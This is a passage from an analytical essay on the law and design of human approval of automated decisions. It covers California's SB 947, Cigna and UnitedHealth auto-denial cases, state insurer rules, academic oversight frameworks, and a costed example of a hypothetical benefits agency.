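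Employers seem to find the standard hard to meet too. On the day it issued the draft, the ICO reported on discussions with more than 30 employers about recruitment. The employers often relied solely on automated tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*. An ICO impact assessment (2026) also found evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. The employers were not a random sample, so the findings cannot show how common token review is in Britain.

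The final guidance still appeared to be pending in mid-November, when the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice is due to follow. Article 22D also lets ministers make regulations on what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement in particular kinds of case. These could require a minimum review or declare that a quick approval is enough.

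## American rules on human approval of firings and denials of care

The United States has no general counterpart to Article 22, so lawmakers regulate human approval one kind of decision at a time. California's new law on firings lets any person act as the approver but specifies what that person must check. Many states' health insurance rules require a physician to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

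### What California will require before a firing

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers public and private employers of any size. The act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), applies to software that uses techniques such as machine learning or statistical modelling to produce a score, classification or recommendation that assists or replaces human discretion. It does not apply to plain databases or calculators.

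An employer may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. The reviewer can use the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as personnel files, evaluations, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. The employer may not use the output for the decision if the employer cannot corroborate it or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

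The statute lets reviewers use either the underlying data or other information, so they can rely entirely on data that the system has already used. This duty is lighter than the one TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) described, which reported that reviewers must supply their own evidence. Rechecking the same data is enough to catch a miscalculation, but it will not reveal that the data were wrong or incomplete.

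The statute does not define "primarily", and the National Law Review (2026) predicts litigation over the word. Suppose a manager has doubted a worker for months and dismisses him the day after his productivity score drops. The score was the primary basis if that means what prompted the dismissal, but perhaps not if it means what supplied most of the evidence against him. An employer that successfully argues the score was not primary does not have to corroborate it or give the worker notice.

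Once someone shows that an employer used a system for a covered decision, the law requires the employer to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules on review and notice. A California employer without records would face the same difficulty as Uber did in Amsterdam.

A drafting flaw may limit this protection. The clause that shifts the burden of proof refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the law's main duties concern discipline and termination. Deactivation usually means cutting off a gig worker's account, which an earlier version of the bill covered. An employer could argue that the burden does not shift in an ordinary dismissal, although a court might decide that dismissal for misconduct is a form of discipline.

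### The bill that Newsom vetoed

The law is Senator Jerry McNerney's second attempt. Newsom vetoed the first, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025), a year earlier. He objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that applied to even innocuous tools, and to a ban on using customer ratings as a system's main input. According to Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, he also thought that forthcoming state privacy regulations addressed some of the same issues and wanted to see how well they worked first.

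SB 947 was narrower from the start, and legislators weakened it further before passing it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026), describes the June 2026 version, which required an independent investigation.

| | Vetoed bill, 2025 | SB 947, June 2026 | SB 947 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it protects | Employees and independent contractors | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
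| Notice before the system is used | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer's task | Review the output, and compile other relevant information if there is any | Investigate independently | Corroborate the decision from the system's data or other information |
| If the output cannot be corroborated | No express rule | Employer may not use it | Employer may not use it |
| What the worker can request | A copy of 12 months of her data | A copy of 12 months of her data, the output and the corroborating evidence | A "meaningful, objective description" of her data |

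SB 947, the enacted law, is stricter than the vetoed 2025 bill in one respect, because the 2025 bill would have let an employer act on a system's output even if the reviewer found no support for it. But SB 947 lets the reviewer check only the data that produced the output, whereas the 2025 bill would have required her to look for other information beyond the output.

Removing the requirement to notify workers before using a system also weakens the rule on proof. A worker can shift the burden of proof only by showing that the employer used a system, and the employer has to tell her so only if it relied primarily on that system. An employer that falsely says it did not may therefore never be challenged. Newsom's privacy regulations could fill part of this gap, since SB 947 leaves them in force for the businesses they cover.

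Business groups objected to the law for the opposite reason. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the committee that the June version regulated low-risk tools, exposed small employers to costly litigation and would discourage software that could reduce bias. They have a point about uneven treatment. Employers in California can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, but SB 947 requires a manager who relies on a well-tested score to corroborate it, and places no such duty on one who fires someone on a hunch.

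### An attendance case

This case extends an example from another National Law Review (2026) article, with invented figures. A warehouse's software reads timecards and labels workers chronically absent if they miss more than eight shifts in 90 days. It flags a worker who missed ten. Seven of those absences were legally protected family leave. Her personnel file records this, but her timecards show all ten absences the same way. Her manager has no other complaint about her and wants to dismiss her.

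The law applies because the label is a classification that assists a human decision. The employer is relying primarily on the label, so a reviewer must corroborate the decision. If she opens the personnel file, she will find the leave and conclude that the label is misleading, and the employer then cannot use it.

But the statute also lets her work from the timecards, where she would count ten absences and find the output correct. The worker's lawyer could reply that the law requires her to corroborate "the decision", and that ten absences support the label without showing that dismissal was justified. The statute's wording partly supports each side, because its next paragraph refers to corroborating "the ADS output", meaning the output of the automated decision system.

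If the employer dismisses the worker, it must send her a separate notice in plain language. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on an automated system, that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, and that retaliation is illegal. It must also give contact details for someone who can tell her more. That person does not have to be the reviewer, and the notice does not have to name the reviewer.

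The worker can then ask for a description of her data. If the answer is "ten absences between March and May", she will probably recognise the weeks she spent with her newborn. She may quickly see what the reviewer missed, but only after losing her job, and SB 947 does not require the employer to reconsider.

She has other remedies. Dismissing her for taking protected leave would violate other laws, and SB 947 forbids using an automated system to break them. She can complain to the state's labor commissioner, who can investigate and impose a penalty of $500 per violation. Public prosecutors can sue and seek punitive damages. The bill gives workers no right of their own to sue, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. But workers may try to enforce it through a separate California statute that lets employees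 pursue labor code violations, according to the National Law Review.

### What SB 947 does for accuracy, accountability and dignity

The duty to corroborate serves the corrective role, and the committee's analysis gives an example of an error it could prevent. A company put AI cameras in its delivery vans, and the system penalised drivers when other cars cut them off. A reviewer would have to watch the video to see the other car, because the list of safety incidents would not show it. However, SB 947 might not have helped those drivers, because they lost a bonus, and that may not count as discipline.

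The law also sensibly places the penalty and the burden of proof on the employer, and the reviewer has no personal liability under the act. This avoids the liability sink that Lawton and colleagues describe in hospitals. An employer can still blame the reviewer internally, but a regulator will ask the organisation that set her workload why a review failed.

Supporters also appealed to dignity. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the union federation that sponsored the law, urged Newsom to protect "the dignity of work" and said that an algorithm should not fire people. The enacted text satisfies the strong claim about dignity as far as a human corroborator can, but it does less for the weak claim. The reviewer may interview witnesses but does not have to speak to the worker before dismissing her. The June version would at least have let her see the evidence the reviewer used. Under the enacted text,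 she receives an honest statement that software was the main reason, a description of some data, and a person to call.

### Why insurers needed a doctor's signature

American health insurers employ physicians, called medical directors, to decide whether to pay for care. Laws and regulations in many states require a medical director to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Regulators told ProPublica, which investigated the insurer Cigna with The Capitol Forum, that they expect medical directors to examine patient records, check the coverage policy and apply their expertise. California's regulations require a "thorough, fair and objective" investigation.

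The signature therefore implied that someone trained in medicine had considered the patient. Requiring it also made small claims expensive to deny. A nurse would screen a claim before a medical director reviewed it, and former executives said that processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars. Alan Muney, a former pediatrician who helped design Cigna's system, explained that it was cheaper to pay low-value claims than to review them. The requirement therefore protected patients with low-value claims, though probably nobody intended it to.

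Muney's team removed that friction with PxDx, a list Cigna compiled of the tests and procedures it accepted for each diagnosis. The software turned down claims that did not match the list and sent them to a medical director, who signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50.

According to company records that ProPublica saw, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year.

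Cigna had been paying for every test of the autonomic nervous system without review. It planned to add the test to the list, which would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a denial. If a proper review cost a few hundred dollars, reviewing each of those claims would have cost Cigna more than it saved, so the denials were worthwhile only because signing them cost much less.

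Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received one of Dopke's letters. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test, saying it was not "medically necessary", although the test had confirmed he lacked vitamin D. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified and Cigna paid.

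Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It said the description of its doctors rejecting claims without examining them was "incorrect", but declined to explain further. It also said its reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. This fairly corrects some accounts of the case, but patients who expect to be left with the bill may refuse later tests.

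Muney argued, more persuasively, that the list identified claims Cigna was entitled to reject anyway. ProPublica's records do not show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong, and a careful doctor might have upheld most of them. But the states required medical judgement, and the speed of the sign-offs is strong evidence that the doctors did not exercise it.

Patients have sued Cigna in a federal court in California. On 30 October 2026, they asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million members (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). They argue that a class action is the only realistic way to handle the case. This is plausible because many of the disputed bills were for a few hundred dollars.

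### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group concerns the subtler influence of nH Predict, a tool developed by its subsidiary naviHealth. The tool compares a patient with about six million others in a database and predicts how many days of care the patient will need after leaving the hospital. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died.

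The plaintiffs say the algorithm made the decision. UnitedHealthcare answers that only medical directors decide on coverage, using Medicare's criteria, and that its staff use the tool to suggest and plan care, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025).

Both descriptions could be accurate. A medical director can sign every denial while the prediction determines when each patient's file reaches her and what everyone expects her to do with it. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports that naviHealth's documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day prediction, the margin is less than five hours.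 If this account is right, the employees who prepared cases for the medical directors had good reason to treat the prediction as an instruction.

The complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials, and that about 90% of the appealed denials were reversed. Social media posts often cite this second figure as a "90% error rate" for nH Predict. But of 1,000 denials, two would be appealed and at most two reversed. Those patients may have had unusually strong cases or supplied new evidence, so nobody can infer the error rate for the other 998. The reversals still show that some denials were wrong even though medical directors had signed them.

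In February 2025, the judge held that federal law barred most of the plaintiffs' claims because Lokken and the others had private Medicare plans, which the federal government regulates. Claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith survived because the court could resolve them by reading the insurance documents. The case may therefore depend more on what the company promised its customers about who would decide than on what a regulator would consider adequate review. HEALTH CARE un-covered listed the suit as one of three that large insurers were still defending in October 2026, along with the Cigna suit and one against Humana, which used the same tool.

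### Newer rules for insurers

State legislators have responded by describing the physician's task in more detail. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue can do so. That reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances, which gives the patient a kind of hearing through her doctor.

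SB 1120 also regulates the software. A tool may not base its determination solely on data about a group, which is what nH Predict is mainly accused of doing. Insurers must periodically review how the tool performs and let state regulators inspect it. These rules address faults that a physician reviewing a single patient's file cannot see.

Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, targets batch signing more directly. A medical director must review each denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement, and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. Signing fifty denials in ten seconds would clearly violate this rule, but it would be much harder to catch a director who opens each file, glances at it and agrees with the software.

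Neither law would necessarily have helped Lokken, because states have little power over private Medicare plans. States also generally cannot regulate health plans in which the employer pays workers' medical bills itself and hires an insurer only to process claims.

Traditional Medicare, which the federal government runs directly, has mostly avoided the problem by rarely requiring approval in advance. It made fewer than 400,000 advance reviews in 2023, about one for every hundred people it covered, while private Medicare plans made nearly 50 million, or almost two per person. The WISeR pilot, which began in six states in January 2026, extends advance review to some services that Medicare considers prone to waste. Private companies use AI to help assess the requests, and licensed clinicians must make any recommendation not to pay.

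The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent. A clinician at one of them has the required licence, but her employer earns more when she agrees with a proposed refusal than when she rejects it. Requiring a licensed clinician to decide does not remove that pressure, so the pilot also needs to check whether outside reviewers uphold the companies' refusals.

### Software that chooses whose case a person reviews

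All these health insurance rules let software approve claims but require a clinician to refuse them. This makes sense, because patients rarely object when an insurer pays, and sending every claim to a doctor would delay everyone's payment. But software that never refuses a claim still determines which claims a clinician might refuse. For example, before Cigna changed its list, no patient who had the nerve test risked a medical denial, and afterwards thousands a year did.

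A conscientious reviewer cannot correct for this. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims from each of two towns, and 500 claims from each town are medically unnecessary. Its software flags 1,000 claims from the first town and 2,000 from the second, including 400 of the unnecessary ones from each. Physicians read every flagged claim with the same care, rejecting all the unnecessary ones and wrongly rejecting one in ten of the necessary ones.

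| | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Unnecessary claims among them | 400 | 400 |
| Sound claims among them | 600 | 1,600 |
| Sound claims wrongly rejected | 60 | 160 |

Patients in the second town receive more than two and a half times as many wrongful denials. No physician treated them differently, and no individual file contains a sign of the problem. The physicians never see the 100 unnecessary claims that the software passed in each town. To discover the pattern, someone would have to compare the flagged claims with the unflagged ones. The duty to review each denial does not require anyone to do this, though SB 1120's provisions on inspecting tools come closer to requiring it.

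SB 947 has the same limitation. In the warehouse, the reviewer checks whether the flagged worker missed ten shifts. She has no reason to ask whether supervisors excuse some workers' absences and leave them off the timecards, or whether the software reads timecards only from the night shift. The software can be correct about every worker it flags and still single them out unfairly. The law prohibits using a system to violate civil rights law, but proving that such a pattern is discriminatory requires data on the people the software did not flag.

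### What a regulator can check

Regulators can verify that an approver exists and is qualified. Van Terheyden's denial letter named a licensed physician, so it would have satisfied a rule that required only a name and a licence. SB 947 does not require even a name, although the employer would probably have to identify the reviewer if it had to prove a review took place.

Review time is more informative, but mainly when it is very short. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards of how many PxDx cases they had handled, and those records became the best evidence against the company. An average of 1.2 seconds is too short for anyone to read a file, but an average of four minutes would not show that anyone had read one. An employer that knew regulators were checking could also keep each file open for longer.

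A record of the evidence a reviewer consulted would be harder to fake. SB 947 does not expressly require one, but CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) advises employers to document each review, and the burden of proof gives them a reason to. In the attendance case, the record would show whether the reviewer opened the personnel file or only the timecards, but not whether she noticed the leave if she did open the file.

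Arizona's requirement of independent judgement is the hardest to verify, because a signature looks the same whether the doctor agreed after careful review or out of habit. Successful appeals provide some outside evidence. But Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, and if the other 95% pay the bill or give up, no one outside the company checks whether the doctor who signed was right.

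## Whether to redesign the approval step or use other safeguards

A regulator can learn very little from a signature about what the approver did. Lawmakers could specify her job, give her the means to do it, and require evidence that she did it. Alternatively, they could stop requiring approval and protect people through audits, hearings or stricter liability for the organisation. Supporters of each response accept most of the evidence that approvers perform badly, but they disagree about whether better rules could fix this at a reasonable cost.

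### Stating what the approver is for

Crootof and colleagues think rule-makers who require a human should state which role the human is meant to fill. In one of their examples, the driver of an automated truck might be there to correct the software, keep a job or absorb liability.

They suspect that few designers would admit to wanting someone to absorb liability. They suggest that regulators could scrutinize a company less if it defends its description of the approver's role well, and fine a company that gives a false description or none. But an honest description would not protect anyone by itself. A benefits agency could truthfully declare that its caseworkers are there only to slow the process down, and a regulator would still have to decide whether that is good enough.

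Crootof and colleagues also want the law to govern the whole system of people, software and management. They criticise the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act because it required developers to build systems that people could oversee, but required the organisations deploying them to do little more than follow the instruction manual. Nobody had to train the overseers or plan their shifts to keep them alert. The final Act requires deployers to provide training, authority and support. But it still divides the duties between developer and deployer, which risks leaving nobody responsible for how well the person and the software work together.

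An approver may also be afraid to use the authority she has. Many American states require doctors to consult a program that scores a patient's risk of misusing opioids. The program's maker says the score does not replace the doctor's diagnosis, but a doctor who prescribes opioids to a patient with a high score risks prosecution. Better training or a clearer display would not remove that risk.

### Lessons from trains, reactors and medical devices

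American safety regulators already write rules that account for the limits of human operators. Crootof and colleagues describe three examples, of which the Federal Railroad Administration's rules are the most detailed. Companies that design systems to stop trains automatically must keep the operator involved for at least 30 minutes at a time, so that she does not lose track of events or rely too heavily on the machine. They must warn her before she has to act and tell her what the automation did and why. Displays may use no more than seven colours. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so that someone can later compare them with experience.

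Since the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has required some applicants to submit a control-room design that reflects the latest knowledge of human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Its guidelines for these designs are 563 pages long. The Food and Drug Administration requires manufacturers of certain medical devices to test whether the intended users can operate them effectively. The FDA's guidance is more general, partly because people use medical devices in very different places, including moving vehicles.

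Rules on human approval are harder to write than rules for preventing a crash or a meltdown, because their goal is often less clear. Crootof and colleagues doubt that regulators could easily verify that a human protects fundamental rights, since people disagree about what counts as fair. They also acknowledge that such heavy regulation may not be worthwhile where lives are not at risk.

The railway practice of recording assumptions would be easy to copy. The invented benefits agency assumes that a caseworker can recognise a wrong decision to stop payments in 4.2 minutes. If the agency had to test that assumption on old files whose correct outcomes it knew, it would soon find that she misses four errors in five.

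Teaching approvers to distrust the system is a riskier remedy. Crootof and colleagues point out that people who distrust a system may overrule it when it is right, especially when its advice is surprising.

### Three ways to connect a person to a program

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses computability theory, the mathematical study of what programs can compute, to describe how a person can take part in a decision. It starts with the oracle machine, a program that can pause, ask an outside source called an oracle a question, and continue with the answer. In the paper's version, the oracle is a human, who may answer wrongly or inconsistently.

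They call a question a real query only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs. A program that asks for a caseworker's opinion and then ignores it has not made a real query. The power to halt the program does not count as a real query either. The table shows the resulting set-ups, with examples from the benefits agency.

| Set-up | What the person can do | Mathematical counterpart | Example |
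|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Let the program finish or halt it | A total function, whose output does not depend on the person | A caseworker accepts or blocks a proposed stop |
| Endpoint action | Answer one real query, and her answer is the output | A many-one reduction | She chooses whether to stop, reduce or continue the payment |
| Involved interaction | Answer several real queries, possibly without a fixed limit, while the program computes between them | A Turing reduction | The program asks whether the claimant was caring for a relative, recalculates, and then asks about dates |

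An ordinary approval step is therefore only trivial monitoring. That label understates the caseworker's power in one respect, because when she blocks a decision to stop payments, the program produces no output but the claimant keeps her income, which is what matters to the claimant. The label is more useful for showing the caseworker's limits. She can't reduce the payment instead of stopping it, or correct a date and have the model recalculate.

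Chiodo and colleagues sort the failures of such arrangements into five categories: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. Someone who can only halt a process may grow tired or lack the courage to halt it. In an endpoint action, the person contributes only once, and a confusing screen or a short deadline can spoil that contribution. In a long interaction, fatigue and small biases accumulate, and the number of exchanges can make it hard to see that none of them changed much.

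They acknowledge that the mathematics leaves out human limits. In theory, a program that asks twenty yes-or-no questions could instead list every combination of answers and let the person choose once. The two designs can compute the same result, but nobody could use the list because it would have 2²⁰ entries, or just over a million.

### Whether better explanations make responsibility less clear

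Chiodo and colleagues want the law to favour involved interaction. Each real query reveals something about what the program is doing, so a series of queries breaks one opaque computation into several smaller ones. But they argue that this also makes responsibility harder to assign. If a caseworker answered nine questions and the model recalculated after each, it may be impossible to tell which answer or calculation led to a wrong stop. If she only accepted a finished proposal, her contribution is obvious, but the computation behind the proposal remains opaque. They call this trade-off between explainability and responsibility unavoidable.

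Their formal definitions do not prove this. The argument depends on how hard it is to trace causes through a long exchange, and good records make tracing easier. If the agency keeps the answers and the exact version of the model, an investigator can rerun the case with one answer changed and see whether the payment would have continued. Chiodo and colleagues maintain that an answer's effect may remain unknown even when the answer is recorded. This is most plausible when several answers matter only in combination, or when a different answer would have led to different questions.

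Responsibility is also less clear in simple set-ups than the trade-off implies. A signature shows who acted last, and blaming that person is how a moral crumple zone forms. Chiodo and colleagues share this worry and suggest that courts learn from British asbestos cases. Workers had developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after several employers exposed them to asbestos, and nobody could prove which exposure had caused it. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to its share of the exposure. A court could divide liability for a wrong decision between a developer and a deployer in the same way, without identifying the step that caused it. But the court would need some measure of each party's contribution, and AI-assisted decisions have no obvious equivalent of years of exposure.

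### Checking an approver's working conditions

Gaube and colleagues' framework, which came out of a 2025 computer science seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, breaks the overseer's job into conditions that an organisation can check separately. To recognise a problem, the overseer must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To act on it, she needs authority, skill and willingness, and the action must be practical in the time available. In the benefits agency, the claimant's latest letter is missing from the file, so training the caseworker to resist automation bias would not help her take the letter into account.

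Gaube and colleagues turned these conditions into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down each person's duties showed that responsibility could get lost between two official overseers. The trials suggest the template helps organisations find such gaps, but they did not measure whether it reduces errors. The template's stated purpose is to reduce harm, so an organisation could complete it without considering whether anyone will listen to the person affected.

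### What each role requires

The table lists what an approver would need to fill each of the four roles most often disputed, and what evidence could show that she had filled it.

| Role | What she must know | What she must be able to do | What she needs time for | What record would help to show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Her legal duties and the system's error rate | Refuse a proposal without penalty | The checks a careful person in her job would make | Her name, what she saw, her reasons and her workload that day |
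| Dignitary | The affected person's own account | Respond to it, and change the result if it warrants a change | Listening and replying | The person's account and a reply that addresses it |
| Justificatory | The facts and rules that actually produced the result | Explain them in plain language | Tracing the reasons and answering questions | The explanation, which someone can compare with the system's log |
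| Corrective | The system's usual mistakes and facts it may lack | Change or delay the result | Forming her own view and investigating doubts | Her view before and after seeing the proposal, and her results on test cases with known errors |

None of these records is conclusive. A transcript can show that a claimant spoke to a caseworker, but not that the caseworker took her seriously. Test cases are the most informative because they show whether an approver can do the job, not just whether she followed the procedure. The agency could mix a few old files into each day's work, as long as no real payment depended on them.

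One person often cannot fill all four roles. In a hospital, the radiologist who can best answer in court for her reading of a scan may never meet the patient, while the nurse who talks to the patient cannot explain why the tool flagged a shadow. If the radiologist visited every patient, she would read far fewer scans.

An approver can face conflicting demands within a single decision. To catch errors, she should form her own opinion before she sees the system's recommendation. To explain the decision, she has to study the system's reasons, which may persuade her even when they are poor. She can do both, in that order, but it takes longer. Holding her liable can also encourage her to agree with the system. If she knows a court may read her notes, she may spend a hearing protecting herself instead of listening.

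An organisation could divide the roles between several people, but it would have to name one person for each role to avoid recreating the problem that Gaube and colleagues found in hiring.

### The case for relying less on approvers

In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2025) argues that giving the physician final responsibility no longer reflects modern medicine. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), he discusses an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others, because it had learned to recognise features of the original hospital's surroundings. A physician looking at a single X-ray is unlikely to discover such a fault, but testing the tool at several hospitals can easily reveal it.

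Price would keep clinicians in the loop for now, with limited and clearly defined tasks. In the long run, he wants regulators to test whether tools are safe with very little clinical supervision, and experts to check random samples of results once the tools are in use. He told Michigan Law, his own law school, that a tool that does an ophthalmologist's work loses its value if an ophthalmologist must check every answer. Patients in a town with no ophthalmologist would be no better off. His proposal would help these patients most, because they might otherwise get no diagnosis. It is a weaker argument for removing a doctor who is already available and has time to help.

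Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that lawmakers are most eager to require a human when the stakes are highest, given the evidence that automation works well in fields such as health care and transport. If human review makes decisions worse, it does the most harm when the stakes are high. But people who could lose their liberty or income also have the strongest claim to a hearing and to someone who must answer for the decision. Lobel's point is therefore a serious objection only to laws meant to make decisions more accurate.

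### People before, after and above the decision

Jeremias Adams-Prassl makes the broadest attack on the European approach. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, he concludes that the right in Article 22 of the GDPR has failed at all its aims, from making decisions accurate to protecting dignity. In *Should we ban automated decisions?* (2025), he traces this failure to lawmakers misunderstanding the technical research on humans in the loop. He also thinks that one rule cannot suit fields as different as consumer credit and health care, and notes that courts and regulators have applied it inconsistently.

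It is too strong to say that the right "failed", because it helped three Uber drivers win in Amsterdam. Adams-Prassl could reply that the drivers benefited from being able to challenge the decision afterwards, and that the reviewers had done nothing for them. His explanation also applies better to human approval as a way to correct errors than as a protection of dignity. The French legislators of 1977 wanted humans to keep making court decisions even though they accepted that judges make mistakes, so research showing that people are poor overseers does not refute them.

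He and four colleagues described their alternative in a 2023 blueprint for workplaces:

- Before the decision, employers would inform and consult workers' representatives about the design and settings of a system.
- After it, a worker could obtain a written explanation, discuss the facts with a competent person, and have a mistaken decision corrected.
- Above it, employers would assess each system's effects every year and publish the results.

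Representatives matter in this scheme because a union with the whole workforce's data can find patterns that no single case reveals. Benefits claimants rarely have a union, so an agency that copied the scheme would have to find another body to represent them, such as a welfare charity.

The blueprint still requires meaningful human involvement in one decision, dismissal, on the grounds that it is uniquely harmful and happens at an identifiable moment. Keeping the list of such decisions short was also expected to reduce rubber-stamping. The EU's Platform Work Directive similarly requires a human being to take any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The algorithmic boss* reports that the directive adopted several parts of the blueprint and gives new rights to 43 million gig workers. Adams-Prassl's position is therefore closer to the redesign view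 than his criticism of Article 22 suggests. He would use human approval rarely and rely mostly on other safeguards.

### Institutional review, liability and hearings

Ben Green would replace human oversight of government algorithms with institutional oversight. As Crootof and colleagues describe his proposal, policymakers would first ask whether an algorithm is appropriate for the decision. Before it was adopted, agencies or vendors would also have to test whether people can work with it as intended. Reviewers might have questioned Michigan's practice of averaging wages, but they would not have learned that a particular claimant had been in hospital in March, so such a review cannot entirely replace individual attention.

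Crootof and colleagues also match other safeguards to the roles. Risk assessments and audits can reduce errors. Companies can disclose their reasons for using a system and for reaching a particular result. A right to contest decisions can protect dignity, and making companies pay for the harm they cause can provide accountability.

For example, the law could make the benefits agency compensate anyone whose payments it wrongly stopped, even if no caseworker was careless. The agency could then recover part of the money from the developer if their contract allowed it. The claimant would no longer have to prove what a reasonable caseworker would have noticed in 4.2 minutes. However, the compensation would come from public money, so the managers who chose the model may be barely affected. People who never discover the mistake would also not claim compensation.

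*The right to human decision* distinguishes three rights: to contest an AI's decision before a human reviewer, to opt out of automated decisions, and to exclude machines from certain decisions altogether. A hearing on request is a form of the first. Letting people contest decisions or opt out costs much less than having a human review every case.

### The benefits agency rebuilt both ways

The invented benefits agency illustrates the choice. Each day, its model still proposes 400 payment stops, 20 of them wrong, and each caseworker has seven hours. The following figures are also assumptions.

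In both new versions, the agency writes to claimants two weeks before a proposed stop, gives the reason and offers a telephone call. Sixty claimants ask for a call, including 12 of the 20 the model wrongly flagged, since people with a good answer have more reason to call. A call takes 15 minutes, and reading the file carefully takes 12 minutes. Caseworkers always find the mistake if they do both, and find it half the time if they only read the file. As before, they add no errors of their own.

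In the redesigned version, a caseworker must still approve every stop, but she reads the file and records her own view before seeing the model's reasons. Reading 400 files takes 80 hours and the calls take 15, so the agency needs 14 caseworkers. They correct all 12 errors among the callers and half of the other eight, leaving four wrong stops a day.

In the replacement version, a stop takes effect automatically unless the claimant asks for a call. The 60 calls and files take 27 hours, which leaves the five caseworkers eight hours, enough to check 40 of the other 340 files at random before those payments stop. The 340 files contain eight wrong stops, so the 40 checked files contain an average of 0.94 (8 × 40 / 340), and the caseworkers find half of them. About 7.5 wrong stops a day remain.

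| | Present approval step | Redesigned approval | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Wrong stops left each day | 16 | 4 | About 7.5 |
| What the claimant gets | A decision that a caseworker signed in 4.2 minutes | A warning, a call if she wants one, and a person who has read her file | A warning, a call if she wants one, and otherwise an open statement that software decided |
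| What the caseworker gets | 100 files a day and the blame for missed errors | About 29 files a day and a fair chance to judge them | 12 calls and eight file checks a day, and responsibility only for those cases |
| What a court gets | A name and a signature | A witness, her first opinion and her reasons | The agency as defendant, the model's records and an estimate of its error rate |

The redesigned version is more useful to a court when the dispute is about one claimant's circumstances, because a caseworker considered them and wrote down her conclusion. The replacement version provides better evidence about the model, since its random sample shows how often the model is wrong about people who do not call. The agency could add this check to the redesigned version by having a second caseworker review a random sample of files. In the European Union, the replacement version would also need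 a law that authorised automatic stops and provided safeguards.

The two versions also treat the 380 correctly flagged claimants differently. Both give a call to the 48 who ask for one, but in the redesigned version a caseworker also reads the files of the other 332, who never meet her. Anyone who accepts the strong claim about dignity will think this reading worthwhile in itself. Under the weak claim, those 332 claimants gain little from it, though they could have asked for a call.

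Redesigned approval needs nine more caseworkers than the replacement and prevents about 3.5 more wrong stops a day, which works out to 18 working hours for each additional stop prevented. But this result depends on how many wrongly flagged claimants ask for a call. If only four of the 20 did, the replacement would leave about 15 wrong stops, almost as many as the present system, while redesigned approval would leave eight. Such a low response is a realistic danger, given Michigan's unread questionnaires.

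The agency could instead have those nine caseworkers try to contact the people who did not reply. Their 63 hours would allow about 11 minutes for each of the 340 claimants, enough to try a telephone number and perhaps have a short conversation. A caseworker who got through might learn about an illness or a lost letter that the file does not mention. Caseworkers would still miss claimants who had changed their number, and a careful reading of the file might be the only protection left for them.
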